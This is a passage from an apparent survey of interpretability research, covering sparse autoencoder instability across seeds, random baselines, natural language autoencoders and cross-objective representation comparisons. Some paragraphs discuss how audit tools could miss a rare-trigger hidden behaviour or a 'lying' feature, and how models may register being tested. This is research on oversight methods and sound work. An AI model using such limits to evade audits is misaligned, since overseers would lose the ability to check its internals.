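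The difference came from the data, which varied in two ways. The second network trained on nearly 180 times as many games, which alone could explain its better board model. The kind of game also differed, with one network trained on random play and the other on expert play. Random play reaches many positions that experts would avoid, and predicting random moves requires learning which moves are legal but not which are good. A network that predicts expert moves can also lower its loss by learning which moves experts prefer, and imprecision about positions that experts never reach doesn't raise its loss. So the kind of game might also affect the board model, even under an identical objective.

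Training a third network on 112,000 random games would separate the effect of the number of games from that of their type. Testing the claim about reward would require a different pair of networks with the same architecture and the same games, one trained to predict legal moves and the other to win.

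## Controlled checks on feature extractors trained after the model

Li and colleagues could check each probe's answer on their Othello networks against the real contents of the square. People who train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a language model have no such list of correct answers, because they use SAEs to find features that nobody has listed. The resulting dictionary of features depends on the network's activations, but also on the SAE's loss, its training text and its random initial weights. Several studies measure these influences by changing one while keeping the rest fixed. A feature that disappears when only the SAE's initial weights change is weak evidence about the network, and even weaker evidence about the network's training objective.

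### Two seeds, two dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same network with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Each dictionary entry in their SAEs has an encoder direction, which determines when the entry is active, and a decoder direction, which the entry adds to the reconstruction. Entries come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that matches the entries of two dictionaries one to one and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

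Two SAEs with about 33,000 entries each, trained on a layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their entries. Two SAEs with 131,000 entries each on the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. Training more SAEs slowly reduced the share of entries without a counterpart. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

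The unmatched entries were harder to describe on average, but some had accurate descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model that read this description could usually tell which texts would activate it (a score of 0.865, where 1 is perfect). Its closest partner in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses readable features. This is a problem for the hope, which Paulo and Belrose trace to Chris Olah, that a complete list of features could let auditors verify that a model will never lie. A feature for lying that is missing from one SAE might have appeared with another seed.

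Agreement also depends on the SAE's settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries or allowed more entries to be active at once, and rose when they trained the SAEs for longer. Agreement was higher for SAEs with a sparsity penalty on the size of their coefficients than for those that keep only the k largest coefficients.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise a study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which individual entries often failed to recur, but the subspaces they spanned largely did. This resembles the rotated factors in Locatello and colleagues' theorem, where two sets of axes describe the same plane. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found similar arrangements of entries even in SAEs from different language models. However,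 they kept only pairs of entries that shared at least one of the words they responded to most strongly, so their result describes the parts of the dictionaries that already matched. An auditor has better evidence for claiming that a subspace carries some information than for claiming that the network contains one particular entry.

### Very large activations and the sparsity penalty

An auditor with 131,000 entries to read will probably start with those that matter most to the network's output. Delisle and Tan found that in many models these are the least reproducible. They measured an entry's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much worse the network became at predicting the next token. In five of the ten language models they studied, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important entries had no counterpart in a second SAE, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 entries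 picked at random.

They traced this to *massive activations*, extremely large values that a few units take on a few tokens. Those tokens then attract attention from other tokens. In the middle layers of these models, the values are so large that 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variation in activity lies along one direction.

Suppose an activation has a component of size 10 along this direction, v. An SAE can rebuild it with one entry along v with a coefficient of 10, or with two entries, (v + w)/√2 and (v − w)/√2, each with a coefficient of about 7.07. The w parts cancel and leave 10v. This works for any direction w at right angles to v, so there are infinitely many solutions, and each seed can end up with a different one. Delisle and Tan call such entries *tiles*. They make up about 1 per cent of a dictionary's active entries.

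Tiles look important because of the cancellation. Removing one of the two entries halves the signal along v and leaves the other entry's w part uncancelled. In four models, removing only the part of an entry at right angles to v did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole entry. A large effect in this test may therefore show only that an entry was part of the SAE's own arrangement, not that the network uses a feature in that direction.

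The choice of sparsity penalty affects how stable the solution is. A TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest coefficients, does not penalize their size, so both solutions are equally good if they fit within k. An L1 penalty, which is on the sum of the coefficients, is lower for the single entry (10 versus 14.1). When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 entries that recurred across seeds rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error.

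The table gives the share of the 50 most important entries that recur in another SAE of the same type. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a batch of tokens. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each entry. A gated SAE computes whether an entry is active separately from how strongly it is active, and penalises only the first computation.

| Model | Variation along one direction | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
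|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

(Training failed for one of the gated SAEs on Qwen, so that figure is less reliable.)

With the L1 penalty, the number of partly aligned entries on GPT-2 rose from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, and they still filled 73 per cent of the top 50. These entries became much more consistent across seeds, but the SAE did not switch to one entry for one direction, so the penalty did not work quite as the two-entry example suggests. Agreement between seeds can therefore come from a loss that leads every run to the same arrangement, whether or not the network uses it.

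Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised agreement among the top 50 features from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent, but agreement across whole dictionaries stayed between 44 and 68 per cent. Massive activations explain why the top features are so unstable, but most of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found must have other causes.

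The dominant direction also inflates the usual measure of reconstruction. The SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance, but one direction holds about 99.9 per cent of it, so an SAE could score nearly as well by reconstructing that direction alone. These SAEs left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found a similar problem with average readability. The entries that account for most of an SAE's activity are harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest, but an average over all entries gives them no extra weight.

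### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

If an SAE scores as well on a network that has learned nothing as on a trained one, those scores cannot show that the SAE found something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the finished models, on the same models before any training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they used the trained model but replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

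They then tested model-written descriptions of sampled entries, much as Cunningham and colleagues had. Scores for the noise control were near chance, while scores for the random networks were much closer to those for the trained ones. The random and trained scores overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. Measures of reconstruction quality followed a broadly similar pattern.

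One possible reason is that text is already made of distinct, mostly rare words, and random layers largely preserve this structure. An SAE can then find readable entries even if the network has learned nothing, much as Hermann and Lampinen's probes found colour in an untrained AlexNet. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess transcripts in which trained networks gave much better SAE features than random ones. They suggest that useful concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, may not be rare in the way many words are.

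The two kinds of network can score similarly and still have different features. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. An entry that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers combine words into broader concepts. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth, so most of their entries were probably tied to one or a few words. This is good evidence that random networks give simpler features. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that it is only indirect evidence about abstraction. The measure also does not compare the dictionaries entry by entry.

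Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the SAE instead. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all directions were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance. In a more realistic version with common and rare directions, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the three other designs 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common. The direction for a hidden behaviour that appears only after an unusual trigger would be among the rare ones.

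TopK was therefore the best of the four designs at finding known features, but it agreed least across seeds on the most important entries in several real models. The artificial data had no massive activations and exactly one correct answer, while real activations may include massive ones and may not have a single correct answer. Korznikov and colleagues did not include the ReLU design with an L1 penalty in this test, so its stability on real models does not show that it is accurate.

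They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with parts of the dictionary held at or near their random starting values. In the *frozen decoder* version, the decoder directions never change. In the *frozen encoder* version, the encoder directions never change, which largely fixes when each entry is active. In the *soft-frozen* version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

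The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones on every test. Their descriptions scored 0.88 against 0.90, and they explained 79 per cent of the variance against 85. They also did about as well at causal editing, which tests whether changing some entries for "Paris" can make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with the French language. The claim in Korznikov and colleagues' abstract that their baselines match trained SAEs is true mainly of the soft-frozen one. With a fully frozen decoder, variance explained fell to 58 per cent and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for a trained SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of the entries had description scores above 0.7.

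A soft-frozen direction is also not entirely random, since a cosine of 0.8 leaves up to 36 per cent of its squared length for training to change. The most striking result for fully random decoder directions comes from a test that looks for the one entry that best predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The SAE with the frozen decoder and the trained SAE both reached an accuracy of 0.70. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Even with the decoder frozen, the encoder that determined when entries were active was still trained on the network's activations.

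Korznikov and colleagues suspect, but have not confirmed, that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their random starting directions because most of the reduction in loss comes from small adjustments. If they are right, this would help explain why different seeds give different dictionaries and why longer training makes the dictionaries more alike.

### Changing the loss or the data

In *feature absorption*, the sparsity penalty makes an entry's label misleading. Paulo and Belrose give an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which a dictionary has one entry for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general entry may not activate on "lion", even though it starts with L.

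The penalty favours this. Suppose the network represents "lion" as the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for "starts with L" and one for the animal. Two separate entries need coefficients of 1 each, which add up to 2. A single "lion" entry pointing halfway between the directions rebuilds the same vector with a coefficient of √2, about 1.41, so both the total and the number of active entries fall. The network still represents the first letter of "lion", but the entry labelled "starts with L" no longer shows it. If an entry labelled "deception" had an exception of this kind, an auditor who watched only that entry would miss a class of cases.

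In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that more training data did not consistently reduce absorption, which fits the idea that the loss causes it. But absorption probably isn't the main reason for disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in their SAEs, although their test may not suit the kind of layer they studied.

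Another way to change the loss is to train an *end-to-end SAE*, which Braun and colleagues proposed in 2024. During training, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, the rest of the network runs on it, and the loss measures how much the network's output changes. The network stays frozen, so this is still a post hoc extractor despite its name.

The features could differ if, for example, an activation has a variance of 100 along a direction that later layers ignore and a variance of 1 along a direction that determines the next word. If the SAE can use only one entry, the ordinary loss is lower when the entry covers the first direction, because this leaves an error of 1 instead of 100. An end-to-end loss is lower when the entry covers the second. The ordinary SAE would therefore describe the activation accurately but miss what the network does with it, a weakness that Lampinen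 and colleagues expect from their work on variance. The end-to-end SAE has a different weakness, because it may restore the right output by a route that the network itself does not use.

The choice of training data also affects an SAE's dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 25 million tokens or fewer often reconstructed activations about as well as the reference. But for one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the entries closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. Part of this mismatch may come from the random seed, since SAEs trained on identical data with different seeds also learn different entries. Sampling for variety instead of at random gave higher description scores in 79 per cent of comparisons, although reconstruction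 was usually worse. An SAE's features can therefore become easier to describe without any change in the network.

### Features from high-reward and low-reward reasoning

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward features, shows how these influences can combine. The researchers took solutions to reasoning problems that models had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They labeled 1,000 solutions with rewards of at least 2 "good" and 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5 "bad". They then trained a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 entries on the activations that Llama-3.1-8B produced for these texts. The reward affected only the choice of training examples and was not part of the SAE's loss.

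The silhouette score measured how well the features separated the two classes. It is near 1 for compact groups that lie far apart and near 0 for groups that overlap. The score was 0.005 with all the entries. Keeping only the entries that separated the classes individually, and arranging the solutions on a two-dimensional map according to those entries, raised it to 0.79. However, the entries were chosen using the same solutions, so some of the separation came from the selection.

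Nagilla and colleagues next checked whether the separation had anything to do with the quality of the reasoning. A simple classifier that used only the words of the solutions, not activations, separated good from bad with an AUC of 0.75 on new examples (0.5 is guessing). Of the good solutions, 99 per cent had a final answer in a box, against 69 per cent of the bad ones. All the good solutions had a finished reasoning section, against 83 per cent of the bad ones, and the good solutions were also much longer. These three cues alone gave an AUC of 0.70. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly separate complete solutions from incomplete ones.

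The experiment shows that superficial properties of the text can separate the classes, but the evidence that completeness is the property responsible is weaker. The AUC was 0.70 ± 0.20, and the word classifier did about as well after Nagilla and colleagues removed digits and answer formatting from the text. Differences in vocabulary may matter as much as completeness.

An SAE trained on ordinary text for the same model did not separate the classes, even with its 50 most discriminating entries (a score of 0.02). The separation therefore depended on training an SAE on the selected solutions, though training one on any reasoning text might have been enough. Nagilla and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. They trained the SAE for only 500 steps and report single runs, so another seed might have produced different entries. Two of the entries were easy to read, one for symbolic mathematics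 and one for procedural words such as "formula" and "remember", but neither label shows that the model represents its reward.

### Extractors that write their own descriptions

With an SAE, someone still has to work out what each entry means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an extractor, developed at the AI company Anthropic, whose output is ordinary text. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study:

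1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation vector h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a short description, z.
2. The *reconstructor*, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads z and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

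This loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarise the text leading up to each activation, and trained both parts on these summaries as a *warm start*. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of the summaries. The finished systems explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

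Other methods confirmed some of the discoveries that came from the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another test, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" before the model had started the second line of a couplet. The researchers replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended in about half the attempts.

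The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about a dynasty, for example, they may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and check important findings by other means. In its announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic says that the descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. If a verbalizer wrote "cat" for every passage about dogs and "dog" for every passage about cats, a reconstructor trained with it would learn the swap and recover the activations perfectly, although every description would be wrong.

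An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) comes close to this. The researchers trained natural language autoencoders on the small model Qwen2.5-7B and had Claude write false statements for the warm start. After reinforcement learning, a judge rated 99.3 per cent of the system's claims implausible given the text, but the system still explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent after a normal warm start. Even with the normal warm start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning, while reconstruction improved.

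Reinforcement learning removed material that carried no information. When every warm-start description ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer dropped the sentence within the first 100 of the 780 training rounds. The loss therefore discourages useless statements, but a false statement can survive if it helps the reconstructor tell activations apart. Most of the reconstruction accuracy may also come from a small part of the description. The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a system that wrote only the paragraph about the last token explained 67 per cent of the variance.

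The judge compared the claims with the text, and nobody knows the true content of the activations. Anthropic's larger system was also more accurate. The judge rated 64 per cent of its claims about themes as plausible, but only 24 per cent of its claims about details. Yet it explained only 61 per cent of the variance, less than the Qwen systems did. Reconstruction scores are therefore a poor guide to whether the descriptions are true.

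Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their loss does not require the descriptions to be true, so they rely on the outside checks. Šekrst and Geld accept that these checks show a causal link but dispute what they show about the content. For example, the descriptions sometimes include the claim that a model believes it is being tested, and such claims become rarer when researchers make the prompts more realistic. But the same would happen if the model's internal state only reflected artificial wording. For an auditor, the descriptions are most useful as hypotheses to test, as in the Russian case, where the decisive evidence was in the training data.

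### Controls to ask for

Suppose a report claims that an SAE entry shows a language model tracking its own reward. A reader should first check whether the same procedure produces an entry with much the same pattern of activity in the untrained network, or in one with random weights of similar size. If it does, the claim fails. The reader should also check how many of the dictionaries trained from several seeds contain the entry. If most of them don't, the claim may still hold for a subspace that recurs, but not for the entry.

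Researchers who search a dictionary for the entry that best predicts reward should run the same search on a random dictionary of the same size and compare the two best entries, because the best of 70,000 can seem to predict reward well by luck. The high-reward and low-reward examples should match in length, format and completeness, and researchers should choose the entry on one set of examples and test it on another. If they trained the SAE on text selected by reward, they should also train one on unselected text of the same kind for comparison.

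The last control is to change the entry's activity and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts while unrelated behaviour stays the same. The result depends on how researchers change the activity. Delisle and Tan ranked the entries for GPT-2 by the effect of replacing each entry's values with values it takes elsewhere. Of the top 50 entries, 4 per cent recurred across seeds when they replaced values at every token, compared with 83 per cent when they did so only where the entry was already active. A report should therefore state what replaced the original value and compare the effect with that of changing other entries by a similar amount. An entry that passes all these tests very likely reflects something the network computes, but to attribute it to the reward, researchers would still need a comparable network trained on a different objective.

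## Comparisons of networks trained on different objectives

To find out whether different objectives gave two networks different features, researchers run both networks on the same inputs and compare how each one arranges those inputs relative to one another. They can't compare activations one by one because the units of one network have no obvious counterparts in the other, and the two networks may not even have the same number of units. Hermann and Lampinen compared the arrangements by correlating the distances between pictures. Most of the later studies use one of two other measures.

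### Two measures of similarity

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares two tables of similarities. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) used the common linear version. Let X hold the first network's representations, with one row per input, and let Y hold the second network's for the same inputs.

1. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the first network's vectors for inputs i and j.
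2. Centre both tables to get K′ and L′. This has the same effect as first subtracting the average representation from every row of X and of Y.
3. Treat each centred table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine between the two lists: CKA = (K′·L′) / (‖K′‖ ‖L′‖).

The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant leaves the result unchanged.

Suppose the inputs are a red square, a red triangle, a blue square and a blue triangle. One network represents only colour, as +1 or −1, and another represents only shape in the same way. Their CKA is 0. A third network represents both properties at equal strength, and its CKA with the colour network is 0.71. If the third network represents colour three times as strongly as shape, the CKA rises to 0.99, although the third network still encodes shape perfectly and the colour network does not encode it at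 all. CKA can therefore miss a weak feature, as can the other methods that depend on large variation.

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* ignores distances and asks only which inputs are close together. For each of n inputs, it lists the k nearest other inputs in each network, and then averages the share that the two lists have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, two unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours by chance.

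Neither measure shows which features two networks share. Because CKA ignores rotation, two networks can score 1 even if each unit in the first responds to one factor and each unit in the second responds to several. A high score therefore does not mean the two networks are equally easy to read.

### Differences in the last layers

The cleanest way to test an objective's effect is to change only the objective. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks to classify ImageNet pictures with nine different losses, keeping the pictures, labels and architecture the same. The standard loss is softmax cross-entropy. Among the others, label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 100 per cent, sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and cosine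 softmax scores each class by the angle between its weights and the features.

Kornblith and colleagues trained eight networks with each loss. They froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer to recognise other things, such as dishes of food or models of car. In a separate test, they continued training the whole network on the new task (*fine-tuning*). The table gives percentage accuracy for five of the losses.

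| Loss | ImageNet | Food, frozen | Cars, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

The networks' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on ImageNet, but by 45 points on cars when their weights were frozen. Every loss that gave significantly higher ImageNet accuracy than softmax also separated the classes more in the last hidden layer, by shrinking the variation within each class. This is a step toward neural collapse. It helps the network predict the original labels but removes differences between pictures of the same class that another task may need.

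Measured by CKA, most layers were highly similar whatever the loss, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third of the network. The similarity of the earlier layers helps explain why fine-tuning removed the gap. Because the later layers differ, an auditor can get different information from the last hidden layers of two classifiers with the same labels and nearly the same accuracy. These tests measured what a linear classifier could recover, not whether a person could make sense of the features.

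Grigg and colleagues compared objectives that differ much more. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with three training runs for each objective. Some networks learned from the class labels. Others used SimCLR, a contrastive method that doesn't use labels. SimCLR distorts each picture in two random ways and trains the network to recognise the two versions as the same picture.

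Each block in a ResNet computes a change and adds it to its input. After the first few layers, these changes differed between SimCLR and the supervised network, but the blocks' outputs stayed similar until late in the network. The two methods therefore reached similar intermediate representations by different steps. In the last group of blocks, the outputs diverged quickly. SimCLR's representations became less sensitive to the distortions applied to its training images, as its objective requires, while the supervised network's representations moved sharply towards the class labels. Linear probes for the class still improved with depth in both networks, so SimCLR's features also carried a good deal of information about the classes, even though it was trained without labels.

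Besides having a different objective, the SimCLR networks trained for longer than the supervised ones (1,300 epochs rather than 300) and with stronger distortions. The distortions are part of what SimCLR learns from, but a supervised network trained with the same distortions might also have become less sensitive to them. Kornblith and colleagues found a similar late divergence under tighter control, which makes it more likely that the objectives caused at least part of the divergence here.

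### Sixty-four vision models

Results from comparing two or three networks may depend on the pictures used. Two models might represent raccoons similarly but sunflowers differently. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested this with 64 existing vision models and 23 sets of pictures. They computed the CKA of every pair of models on each set, then checked whether the pairs most similar on one set were also the most similar on another.

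Ciernik and colleagues found that the relative similarities between models were mostly consistent from one set of pictures to another. The correlation between two sets averaged 0.756, but it varied with the kind of model. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from pictures without labels or captions, were the most consistent. Those between supervised models and models trained on pictures with captions were the least consistent. Architecture made little difference, and model size made less difference than the training objective. When they mapped the models by similarity, the models trained with captions and most of the self-supervised ones formed separate clusters, but there were no obvious groups by architecture or size.

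This evidence concerns how stable the similarities are across sets of pictures. The self-supervised models' similarities were the most stable, although the captioned models were the most similar to one another. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie features to particular categories, which then suit some sets of pictures better than others. They also suggest that the difference may arise because they usually read self-supervised models at a different layer, possibly further from the training task.

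The comparison also can't fully separate the objective from the data. Only models trained with captions used the largest data sets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was supervised. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. They write in their title that the objective "drives" consistency, but their evidence is a pattern among existing models, which is weaker than an experiment that changes only the loss.

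### The case for convergence

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if they have different objectives and data, or some process pictures and others text. To test this, researchers gave pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then checked whether pictures that the vision model represented similarly had captions that the language model also represented similarly. This agreement tended to increase with the capability of the language model.

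Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of this increase was an artefact of model size. Large models have wide representations, and with many dimensions per input, CKA is well above zero even for two sets of random numbers. These comparisons had up to eight dimensions per input. Large models also have many layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

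Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and finding the best match again. They repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that shuffled scores rarely exceed. If the real score is s, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.44 if τ is 0.10, but only 0.17 if τ is 0.40.

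Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the number of inputs and the number of neighbours compared (k), not on the model's width. A version of CKA that counts only very close inputs showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis* and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since full convergence would also include agreement about neighbours.

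In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that comparing nearest-neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it connects all the inputs with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, then counts the links that two models share. This overlap also grew with capability after calibration, but the trend weakened when the lengths of the links had to match too. In their view, models converge in their pattern of relations between inputs, both local and global.

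Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied to both in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and in their tests about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind. The tree measure therefore mostly measures the same thing as nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1, and adds little evidence about global structure.

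They also object to the calibration. The chance level of CKA differs between layers and is higher for layers whose activity spreads over more dimensions. When researchers calibrate the best match over all layers, the pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the threshold, even if another pair has the best real match. If that chance level grows quickly with model size, calibration can remove an upward trend even when the real match has improved. Shi and colleagues measured the trend as a rank correlation between CKA and language model size in four families of models.

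| Language models | Best match, raw | Best match, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared fixed middle or final layers, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right, and their results give reason for caution about concluding either way. They tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a significant trend. The direction also depended on how they prepared the activations. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, the trends in CKA and neighbour overlap were 0.70 and 0.84 when they clipped extreme values first, but −1.00 and −0.92 when they only scaled every vector to the same length. The evidence for local convergence is therefore also less secure than the agreement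 between Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues suggests.

The amount of agreement is also small. With k = 10, Shi and colleagues found a median overlap between vision and language models of 9.1 per cent on 256 pictures and 0.85 per cent on 16,384. A larger set should lower the overlap, because the ten nearest neighbours are closer together and harder to tell apart from the next ten. Both figures were well above the levels expected by chance, which are about 3.9 and 0.06 per cent.

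### How differences and convergence can both be real

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that models become more alike as they improve, while the studies of different losses measured the differences that remain at a given level of capability. Vision models could follow this trend and still differ according to whether they learned from labels or captions.

The two groups of studies also compare different layers. Kornblith and colleagues and Grigg and colleagues found similar representations through most of the network and differences near the end. Huh and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues usually reported the best match between any two layers, which could come from the middle even if the last layers had little in common. An auditor who reads a classifier's last hidden layer can't assume that a high best-match score applies to that layer.

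Two objectives can also lead to the same neighbours but different distances. Shi and colleagues proved this for two contrastive losses in a simplified model with a finite set of inputs. With unlimited data, one learner recovers the true squared distances D, and the other learns

2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is a temperature that sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. If t is 0.5, true squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The order stays the same, so every input keeps its neighbours, but the largest distance is now about twice the smallest instead of four times. Nearest-neighbour overlap would be perfect and CKA would be below 1. In simulations with very large samples, the two learners did come to agree on the order of distances and not on their sizes.

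This shows that both findings can be true of the same pair of networks, but it is probably not the main reason real vision and language models differ. Shi and colleagues tried to predict the distances in one real model from those in another. Allowing any increasing curve explained almost none of the mismatch left by a straight line. Most of that mismatch came from pairs of inputs that one model placed relatively close together and the other did not.

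Whichever form of the hypothesis is right, it concerns how networks arrange inputs, not their units or dictionary entries. Two networks could agree perfectly on which inputs are neighbours even if people found one network's features easy to describe but not the other's. To compare how readable networks' features are, researchers therefore have to ask people.

### How well people read six vision models

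Early comparisons examined single units. In 2017, Bau and colleagues checked units against pictures in which people had outlined known concepts, and ranked networks by how many units matched one. This method misses readable concepts that nobody had outlined. Borowski and colleagues later showed people pictures that strongly or weakly activated a unit, and asked which of two new pictures would also activate it strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues used this test on nine networks and concluded that more capable models were not necessarily easier to interpret.

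Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in that test. They repeated it for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones that gave almost no information about the unit, so people should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0 per cent of the time for the ResNet and 53.6 per cent for the transformer, probably because they could use the pictures that did not activate the unit to rule out an answer. In the original study, the ResNet had scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80. Subtracting the new baselines puts the transformer ahead, at about 26 points to the ResNet's 23.

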